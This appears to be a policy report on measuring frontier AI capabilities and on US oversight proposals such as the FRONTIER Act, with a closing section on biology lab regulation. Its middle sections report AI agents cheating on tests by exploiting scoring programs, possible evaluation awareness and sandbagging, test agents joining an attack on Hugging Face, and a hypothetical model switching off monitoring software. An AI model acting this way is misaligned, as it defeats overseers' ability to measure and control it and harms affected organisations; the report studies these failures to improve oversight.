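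The larger set soon stopped giving reliable measurements of the newest models. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally. She had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

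Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of them, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 22 percentage points. Near its midpoint, a curve with a slope of 0.4 falls by about 10 points per doubling of task length, so a 22-point error is equivalent to about two doublings. A model measured at 16 hours could easily have a true horizon of 4 or 64 hours.

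Narrowing the error to half a doubling, or about five points, would take around 100 tasks of this length. METR's actual calculation also uses shorter tasks, but these improve the estimate at the top of the scale only if the curve has the same shape there. Extra runs of the same task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

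Timing people on 100 such tasks would be affordable. If the tasks took 24 hours on average and each was attempted four times, the work would take 9,600 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $960,000, not including designing and checking the tasks.

Frontier models would keep improving before the results arrived, however. Federal agencies start planning a budget roughly 18 months before the fiscal year in which they can spend it. The table shows how much a 16-hour horizon would grow in that time at different rates, counting a working week as 40 hours.

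| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 18 months | New horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 7 times | 3 working weeks |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023, larger task set | 18 times | 7 working weeks |
| 4 months | Round figure for recent growth | 23 times | 9 working weeks |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, larger task set | 73 times | 29 working weeks |

At the four-month rate, 100 tasks at the new frontier would need about 145,000 hours of human work. At the same pay, this would cost $14.5 million, more than CAISI's annual appropriation. Each attempt would also take a full-time worker nine weeks, and the frontier would advance by about another 40% in that time.

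Asking experts to estimate task lengths is much cheaper, and METR already does this for many tasks. But errors in those lengths tend to make the best models look better than they are. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that a correction might lower these models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to measure progress without constantly inventing longer tasks. METR gave people eight hours to speed up a model-training program and randomly assigned them to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The method is promising because it measures people and AI working together, but this was a pilot with a single task.

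METR has also extended its main series. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take much longer and more open-ended work. Progress was still exponential on some abilities, but models did worse when a task called for judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, so for now people still have to do much of the work of writing new tests.

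The longer tasks solve only part of the problem. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is could change beyond 30 hours, the limit of the earlier data. A month-long project may require different abilities from a day's work, and extrapolating the earlier trend cannot show whether it does.

### Britain's hacking tests

UK AISI provides a second measure of the frontier by testing models on simulated cyberattacks. These tests also depend less on human timings, because an agent either completes the attack or doesn't. Measurements by different organisations are useful because a trend in one set of tasks might only reflect how its designers chose them. UK AISI and METR roughly agree on the overall pace. UK AISI calculated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

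The British tests are becoming less useful too, now that GPT-6.2 Astra has completed the hardest simulated attack. If hacking ability also doubles every four months, a test that takes five months to build, as that one did, must be designed for models about 2.4 times as capable as the current best just to match the best models when it is finished. It would have to be harder still to remain useful for a year.

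A simulated attack also gives a concrete result. A minister can easily understand that a model took over a simulated network without help, but may not know what to do about a 16-hour time horizon. However, a pass or fail on one scenario shows little about how far beyond it a model could go. A series needs scenarios at many levels of difficulty, including some that no model can yet finish, and the institute would have to keep replacing the hardest ones.

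### Models that cheat or recognise the test

A score is informative only if the model did the task honestly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI monitor to read GPT-5's written reasoning during tests, which revealed many cases of cheating. An agent can cheat, for example, by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. METR now uses language models and keywords to search its runs for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before it finalizes the scores. In January it also changed or removed some tasks, partly because they were easy to cheat on.

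Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability, or behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it is especially damaging to tests of alignment. Suppose an agent would break its instructions in 5% of real jobs, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would see violations in only 1% of their tests, and running more tests would not bring that estimate closer to 5%.

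METR looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5 and concluded it was unlikely. It relied partly on the model's written reasoning and partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. This was sensible, but the written reasoning is useful only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters, and the checklist depends on OpenAI's candor.

That may not last. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's 50% horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning. UK AISI's figure for mathematics alone is 30 minutes. The same researchers had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. These estimates are uncertain because Astra was close to the top of their scale as well. But a model that can do half an hour of human work without visible reasoning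 could probably also notice a test, or plan a simple way to cheat, without showing it in its text.

Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, or search a model's internal computations for signs that it has recognised a test. The first approach gets harder as models learn more about how people test them. The second suits interpretability research, but evaluators need the company's permission to use it on a closed model.

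### Scores that ignore the agent's steps

Most benchmarks score only the final result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should also examine the test's inputs and everything the agent did. An agent may plan, use tools, pass work to other agents and take thousands of steps. Its intentions often appear in its written reasoning before they affect any action, so a score for the result alone can miss them.

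The record can also show why an agent failed or succeeded. An agent may fail because the testing software crashed, in which case its score doesn't measure its ability. Another may get a perfect score after reading a file it had no permission to open, and the score alone wouldn't show the unauthorized access, which an alignment researcher would want to know about.

*GroundEval* (2026) gives an example involving an office database. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to determine whether a page involving an employee had been created on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent answered that it did not. Two other models graded this answer without seeing the correct one or the agent's search history. They gave it 0.90 and 0.85, presumably because it was well written and plausible.

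This is only one question, and the judges would probably have done better with the right answer in front of them. Even then, they could not have told whether the agent had searched the database or only claimed to. *GroundEval* replaces the AI judges with fixed rules that check whether the answer matches the database's records and whether the agent's steps stayed within what it was allowed to see. This works well when evaluators control the whole environment and know the truth in advance. It would be much harder to apply to a long research project, where several approaches might be reasonable.

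A METR evaluation produces around 1,000 runs, so one person who spent half an hour reading the record of each would need more than 12 working weeks. Automated monitors can narrow the search, but evaluators must then check how often those monitors miss something. The whole process already takes METR at least one to two weeks per model, and it doesn't have the staff to cover every important release. In August 2026 its list of models without published horizons included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

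### Tests that reached real systems

Some evaluations have caused the kind of harm they were supposed to help prevent. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which would mean the attack began as a form of cheating.

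At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. These incidents are too few, and too dependent on what companies chose to disclose, to show how often tests reach real systems. But they happened at two of the most experienced developers, so it would be unwise to assume a new government laboratory would do better without specialist staff and equipment.

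OpenAI reports that the time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. It's unclear how much of this went into making evaluations safer.

Evaluators could respond by isolating agents better, but this makes tests less realistic. They can't observe how an agent would behave on the open internet if it has no outside connection, and the missing connection may also help it recognise a test. Evaluators could build a large imitation of the internet inside a closed facility, with monitors that can stop a run immediately. This would cost much more than an ordinary benchmark, but the expense would be easier to justify if several testing bodies shared the facility.

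### What public money should pay for

The public-good argument applies most clearly to measurements of how long people take to complete long tasks, because every evaluator could use them. Public money should also support tests for deception, evaluation awareness and disobedience, since a developer may be reluctant to pay for results that could delay its product.

Secure facilities and staff to read the agents' records are also strong candidates for government funding, because both are expensive and small non-profits can't easily provide them. A government could run the facility itself and fund outside groups to design the tests, much as Whittlestone and Clark suggested. Researchers with different ideas could then also check one another's results.

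Evaluators would have to keep some of this publicly funded work private so that developers couldn't train on it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the methods, results and retired tasks, and share current tasks only with other qualified testers. Funding agencies that normally expect grantees to share their data would need to make an exception.

Private evaluators, like CAISI, depend on companies' goodwill for access. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports their estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October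 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors speed up their work, which is a plausible concern. But only a binding agreement or a law, perhaps one requiring licensed auditors, could prevent the company from deciding what to redact.

Because frontier models improve quickly, a grant for one fixed set of tasks could easily produce a test that the best models pass before anyone uses it. Congress would do better to fund a permanent team for several years, with freedom to commission new tasks whenever models begin to pass the old ones. The team should start timing people on month-long tasks before any model can complete them, because it will be too late to start once one can.

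## The FRONTIER Act and other plans to put evaluation into law

CAISI and METR can study a closed model only if its developer gives them access. The FRONTIER Act would give some outside auditors a legal right of access to the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit AI developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

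The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments instead. Other members of Congress want the government to test models itself, or to approve them before release. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

### Duties that grow with the developer

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company's duties then depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates:

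| Category | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also register, publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it, and normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
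| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The yearly audit would check only whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but only the licensed organisation would judge whether the company's measures were good enough.

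The framework and audit requirements apply only to companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion but had almost no revenue would therefore be exempt from both requirements, although its unreleased models might be as dangerous as a rival's.

The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If *B* is the expected benefit, and each possible disaster *i* has a probability *pᵢ* and would cause a loss *Lᵢ*, one natural reading is

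*B* > Σ *pᵢLᵢ*.

A model with expected benefits of $30 billion and a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected loss is $20 billion. It would still pass if the developer had refused a $10 million safeguard that would have halved the risk. An auditor would also have to estimate a model's benefits to the world, which no existing safety test measures. Requiring developers to adopt every safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it prevents would be easier to apply and harder to exploit.

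The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The last two are alignment failures or could easily result from one. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill would not cover sycophancy or most everyday failures to follow instructions.

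### One model from training to an adverse audit

Suppose the law is fully in force, and a company with $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over three years trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has registered, published its framework and hired a licensed organisation.

1. **Training and internal use.** The company needs no permission to train the model. Its auditor can ask for unredacted records, interviews and access to systems. The audit covers use inside the company, so it can start before any customer sees the model.
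2. **Release, 1 March.** The company publishes a report on the model, including its risk assessments and their results. It does not have to wait for the auditor or the government to approve.
3. **Adverse report, 1 April.** The auditor finds that the model sometimes switches off monitoring software during long tasks. It recommends that the company restrict the model's permissions, and sends its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time.
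4. **Response, by 15 April.** The company tells the auditor what it has done or plans to do. The auditor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
5. **Disclosure, by 1 May.** The company sends the under secretary a summary of the findings with the auditor's opinion. It also publishes the report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and a few other reasons.

Suppose the opinion on 22 April is that the company's response is inadequate. The company could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing a deadline, refusing access or misrepresenting the findings, but rejecting the auditor's advice is not among the bill's listed offences. The under secretary could order another assessment and write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, though the bill doesn't say what those rules should require. Publicity might be the main pressure on the company.

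The government gets much stronger powers if the danger becomes imminent. If, for example, the auditor concludes on 10 June that the model could soon carry out a major cyberattack on its own, the auditor must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on 15 June, the company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request. The provisional order lapses on 30 July unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and needs a new written finding for each renewal.

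An order could stop training, release or internal use, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model. The company would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, but the company could bring only constitutional claims against it in court until it became final. This would give one cabinet member considerable power for 45 days, though an emergency power that had to wait for a trial would be of little use.

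The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except by this procedure. Written reasons and a deadline would have helped when Commerce acted against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the summer. Officials might still be able to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export control.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more options between advice and emergency action, so that it could make companies fix weaknesses early (Fathom, 2026). A power to fine a company that ignored an auditor's advice without a good reason would fill much of the gap. The company would need a right of appeal, because the auditor might be wrong.

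### A slow start and a thin office

If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. Even if the first licence were issued immediately, very large developers would have another year to hire an organisation, which could then take six months to produce its first report. That report might therefore arrive two years after enactment. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, as they have for recent models, they would grow 64-fold in those two years.

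The delay could also be much longer. The one-year period starts only when the under secretary licenses an organisation that has room for a client. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk. A strict official might conclude in good faith that no applicant qualifies, because models can so easily cheat or recognise tests. An official who disliked the law could reach the same conclusion for other reasons, and the central duty would never take effect. A fixed start date, with government testers as a fallback, would prevent this.

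*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill provides for the under secretary. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that most under secretaries need. The bill sets no term of office and authorizes no money. Its registration fee on large developers may cover only the cost of registration, not the much bigger job of licensing auditors and reading their reports. The post also objects that the under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

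### What changed from the June draft

Seven weeks earlier, in June, Obernolte and Trahan had proposed a different arrangement. The first title of their draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI both the job of overseeing auditors and the money to do it.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses auditors | CAISI's director | A new under secretary |
| Funding | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | A registration fee |
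| Who needs a licensed auditor | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Only very large developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Renewable orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| State laws it would block | Any law specifically regulating how developers build AI models | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
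| Expiry | Three years | None |

The loss of funding is the most damaging change. Under the draft, CAISI could have charged auditors and large developers for the cost of its work and spent the fees without waiting for Congress. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the centre, and the bill that would put CAISI into law authorizes $20 million a year. In the House Science Committee (2026) version of that bill, the centre would work through an under secretary for standards and innovation. If both bills passed unchanged, the government's testers and the official who oversees private auditors could end up in separate parts of the same department.

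The draft also protected employees and contractors who reported violations of AI law. A company that punished a worker for reporting could have been required to reinstate them and pay twice their lost wages. The FRONTIER Act has no such section, which is a serious omission because auditors often don't know which records to request until an insider tells them.

The new bill would limit fewer state laws than the earlier draft, but the limits would be permanent. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. Saxena reports that the draft would also have affected a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on labelling AI-generated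 content.

With one set of rules, companies can spend less on lawyers and testers can compare results more easily. But states might lose working laws to a federal system that takes two years to start or never starts. Congress could avoid this by letting each state rule lapse only when the equivalent federal duty takes effect. State attorneys general would at least keep a role, because they could opt to receive the federal reports and sue developers who broke the federal rules.

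### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bars financial ties between the two and any payment that depends on the result. Licensed organisations must prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. These rules stop obvious bribery, but an auditor can still fear losing next year's contract.

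A simple calculation shows how strong that fear could be. Suppose a client pays a fee *F* each year and would otherwise stay for *T* more years, and that an adverse report raises the chance of losing it by *q*. If the auditor hides the problem instead, there is a chance *d* that the government finds out and revokes a licence worth *V*. Honesty pays only when

*dV* > *qFT*.

If the auditor's fee is $10 million a year and an adverse report carries a 50% chance of losing five more years of work, the report costs the auditor $25 million on average. If the licence is worth $50 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%. Catastrophes are too rare to make detection that likely. Private lawsuits would add little, because the bill makes licensed organisations immune unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Professional pride and reputation also matter, but a regulator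 shouldn't depend on them.

Pollution control provides good evidence on this problem. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 paper by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with the state regulator that changed those terms for a random half of 473 plants. Auditors for those plants were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

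Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a second technician can measure the same chimney, while two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. It would be easier to recheck the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the company ran the tests it described and whether a reported attack works.

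Congress took a more cautious approach to reforming accounting. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted auditors from selling such services to the companies they audit, required independent directors to choose the auditor, and created a board to inspect audit firms. Clients still pay their auditors. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports and supporting material for five years, but it doesn't expressly require a running record of decisions during training.

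The bill lets the under secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, which is its closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. But the bill doesn't require a different organisation to do the extra assessment, so an auditor could end up checking its own work. Congress could fix this by having CAISI, or a second licensed organisation chosen at random, repeat part of every audit.

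It could also use a levy to end the financial link. Every very large developer spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A levy of 0.3% of that spending would raise at least $10 million a year from each developer, as much as CAISI's appropriation. The under secretary could pay auditors from the levy and assign them for fixed terms.

All of these remedies need enough auditors to choose from. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, published in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns that a handful of licensed firms with long waiting lists could hold back the whole industry. A shortage would usefully make it harder for a developer to threaten to dismiss its auditor, because it would have few alternatives. But it would also make random assignment nearly meaningless and discourage the under secretary from revoking a licence. The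 bill would require Congress's audit office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of these organisations. Those reports would reveal a shortage, but public money for training evaluators would do more to prevent one.

### The voluntary programme

None of the administration's three existing measures requires a company to submit a model. Under the executive order of 2 June, the government asks for at most 30 days of early access, which is enough for a standard evaluation but too short for evaluators to design new tests if a model passes all the old ones.

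The White House Accord of 29 September deals more with how companies manage their systems. According to Hindustan Times, the companies promised to work with independent auditors who would check whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is closer to what researchers mean by alignment than the FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophes is. The companies also said they would try to keep their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

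On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or around the middle of February if it began with the first meeting in mid-October.

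RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at that meeting the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said the Force had also agreed on a way to ensure that companies carry out the accord. The study of model control could give alignment research a place in federal policy, though the Force has not announced any money for it.

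### The case against binding rules

The administration's main argument is competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. If American developers had to wait for auditors while Chinese developers did not, the United States might lose its lead and some of its influence over how safely anyone builds AI. Officials can also argue that the accord was faster, since companies signed it within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, while the FRONTIER Act might take two years to produce its first licensed audit.

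The administration could also argue more often that the science is immature. Tests go out of date so quickly that a law naming particular ones could force companies to spend money on obsolete measurements. The Force is reviewing how companies already report hacks and other incidents, and will recommend improvements under existing law. It is reasonable to find out what existing powers can do before creating new ones.

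These are good reasons to keep rules flexible, but weaker reasons to have none. The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of tests to auditors, requires them to keep their methods up to date, and lets companies release models without waiting for approval. It would therefore slow a release much less than a licensing system. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with billions of dollars in revenue, for which a $10 million audit is a small expense.

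A senior executive at OpenAI, one of the companies that would have to pay, endorsed the bill's central idea of compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that audits would cripple the industry, but it doesn't prove that the bill is well designed. A rich company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or prefer a private auditor to a government one.

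A voluntary system works best when a company's own interests already favour caution, so it is least reliable when a test result would delay a valuable product. That is also when the public most needs it. As long as the testing framework stays private, outsiders can't judge whether companies are meeting even voluntary expectations.

### Compulsory tests and federal approval

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test frontier models. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have to start standardised evaluations, some of them classified, within 90 days of enactment. The evaluations would cover loss of control, weaponisation,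 threats to infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not choose.

A developer would have to take part before deploying its model, and hand over the weights and training data if the department asked for them. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, but one that cooperated could still release a model that did badly. The results would mainly help the department advise Congress on a permanent system. The bill would therefore be better at gathering evidence than at stopping a dangerous release.

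| | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Administration's measures | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private organisations | Government testers under the order; outside auditors under the accord | Department of Energy |
| Who pays | The developer | Government for its own tests; probably companies for auditors | Government |
| What triggers a test | Company size; then at least every six months | A company's decision to take part | Training above 10²⁶ operations, before deployment |
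| What the public sees | A redacted report | Whatever the company or government releases | Limited, since some tests would be classified |
| What follows a failure | Advice; suspension if catastrophe is imminent | The company decides | Evidence for Congress, but no automatic ban |
| Status | In committee on 17 September 2026 | In operation | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids the conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act because government testers don't depend on the companies for fees. But these testers depend on politicians, as CAISI's lost directors and halted publications showed. Private auditors with a legal duty to report would be harder for a White House to silence. The two systems would work better together, with licensed organisations doing the regular audits and government scientists rechecking some of them.

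Representative Josh Gottheimer also prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone are not enough, according to the X account amuse. His position could matter more in January, when his party takes control of the House.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, banning superintelligence and requiring federal approval before deployment. If the evidence about a model were unclear, a company could keep selling it under the FRONTIER Act while experts argued, but an approval system would keep it off the market until the argument ended. Approval is the safer default if a single release could cause irreversible harm, but it is much more expensive if most models are harmless, and every delay would give companies a reason to lobby or sue the agency.

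A ban on superintelligence would need a definition that evaluators could apply before anyone built such a system. The word usually means AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, but evaluators already have trouble measuring today's best models. The administration's use of "super intelligence" for all AI would also complicate the drafting. A workable ban would probably have to rely on indirect signs, such as the amount of computing used in training or the share of AI research that a model can do without people.

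The FRONTIER Act has the clearest path forward of the three bills, but little time. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, with the Science Committee also due to consider parts of it. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends, he and Trahan will have to reintroduce it.

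## What oversight did to laboratory research in biology

Opponents of binding AI rules often argue that such rules would slow research as well as products. Nobody can yet test this on a law like the FRONTIER Act, but biology provides some evidence because the United States has overseen laboratory research there in several ways since the 1970s. Research on dangerous pathogens became much more expensive after strict rules took effect, though it's unclear how much of the increase the rules caused. After the government limited federal funding for stem cell research, American output in the field was lower for several years. The guidelines for recombinant DNA probably did less damage, but the evidence for that is weaker.

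### What a pathogen laboratory had to do

"Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that the government considers severe threats to health or agriculture, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the rules on them to 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead. Under a law Congress passed the next year, laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a select agent.

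In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacteria, but the list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had never transferred its samples had not needed to register. Congress closed this gap with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism law in 2002. A laboratory now had to:

- register any listed agent it possessed, and accept federal inspections;
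- submit the names and fingerprints of everyone who needed access, for a security check by the Attorney General;
- keep out "restricted persons", including people under indictment for serious crimes, unlawful drug users and most nationals of countries that the State Department says support terrorism;
- meet federal safety and security standards, and report any theft, loss or release.

Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose could bring up to ten years in prison. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could hurt his hopes of a military career.

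Regulators applied the same controls to every listed agent until a presidential order in 2010 required them to single out the most dangerous. They chose 13 "Tier 1" agents. Laboratories holding these now need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing assessments of their staff, among other precautions.

### Anthrax and Ebola papers per research dollar

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the two laws. They counted papers and authors, traced which institutions published together, and took funding figures from two databases of federal research. They left out papers the rules wouldn't affect, such as reviews. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a comparison.

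Scientists published more papers on the listed agents after 2002, but funding grew much faster. Morse gives the averages, from which one can calculate the change in cost per paper:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
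| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose by half without any select agent rules, perhaps partly because universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola, so the Ebola rise is much smaller than it first looks.

Even the remaining increase may not be due to the rules. Biodefence funding at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of about $1.6 billion a year from 2004. If a field's funding rises eightfold and its output doubles, papers per dollar fall by three-quarters even without new regulation. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research the money funded, or for the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. The comparison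 with *Klebsiella* can't correct for any of this. An unlisted pathogen that received a similar increase in funding would have been a better comparison.

The results on collaboration were mixed. More institutions joined both fields, and they worked together more. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but fewer of the anthrax papers that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules bear most heavily on live bacteria, so it would be odd if they caused that decline. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, made the broader claim that international collaboration had suffered. More new authors also entered the field, but many soon left. Some may have been students who finished their degrees.

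Scientists' accounts help show how the rules could raise costs. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant that she had needed about a month to get clearance for its highest-security area in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to start training in a less secure area. Other scientists complained about having to record exact volumes whenever they moved samples between containers in the same laboratory. The Army adds its own requirements, so Congress is not responsible for all of the delay Hensley described.

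Papers per dollar would not measure some losses, such as the abandoned projects, missed training and loss of institutions' ability to do such work that Berger (2018) lists. In *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*, Wilkie describes how the clearance process halted an Arizona study of Valley Fever, a fungal lung disease already common in the region. The fungus no longer appears on the select-agent list that Morse printed in 2015.

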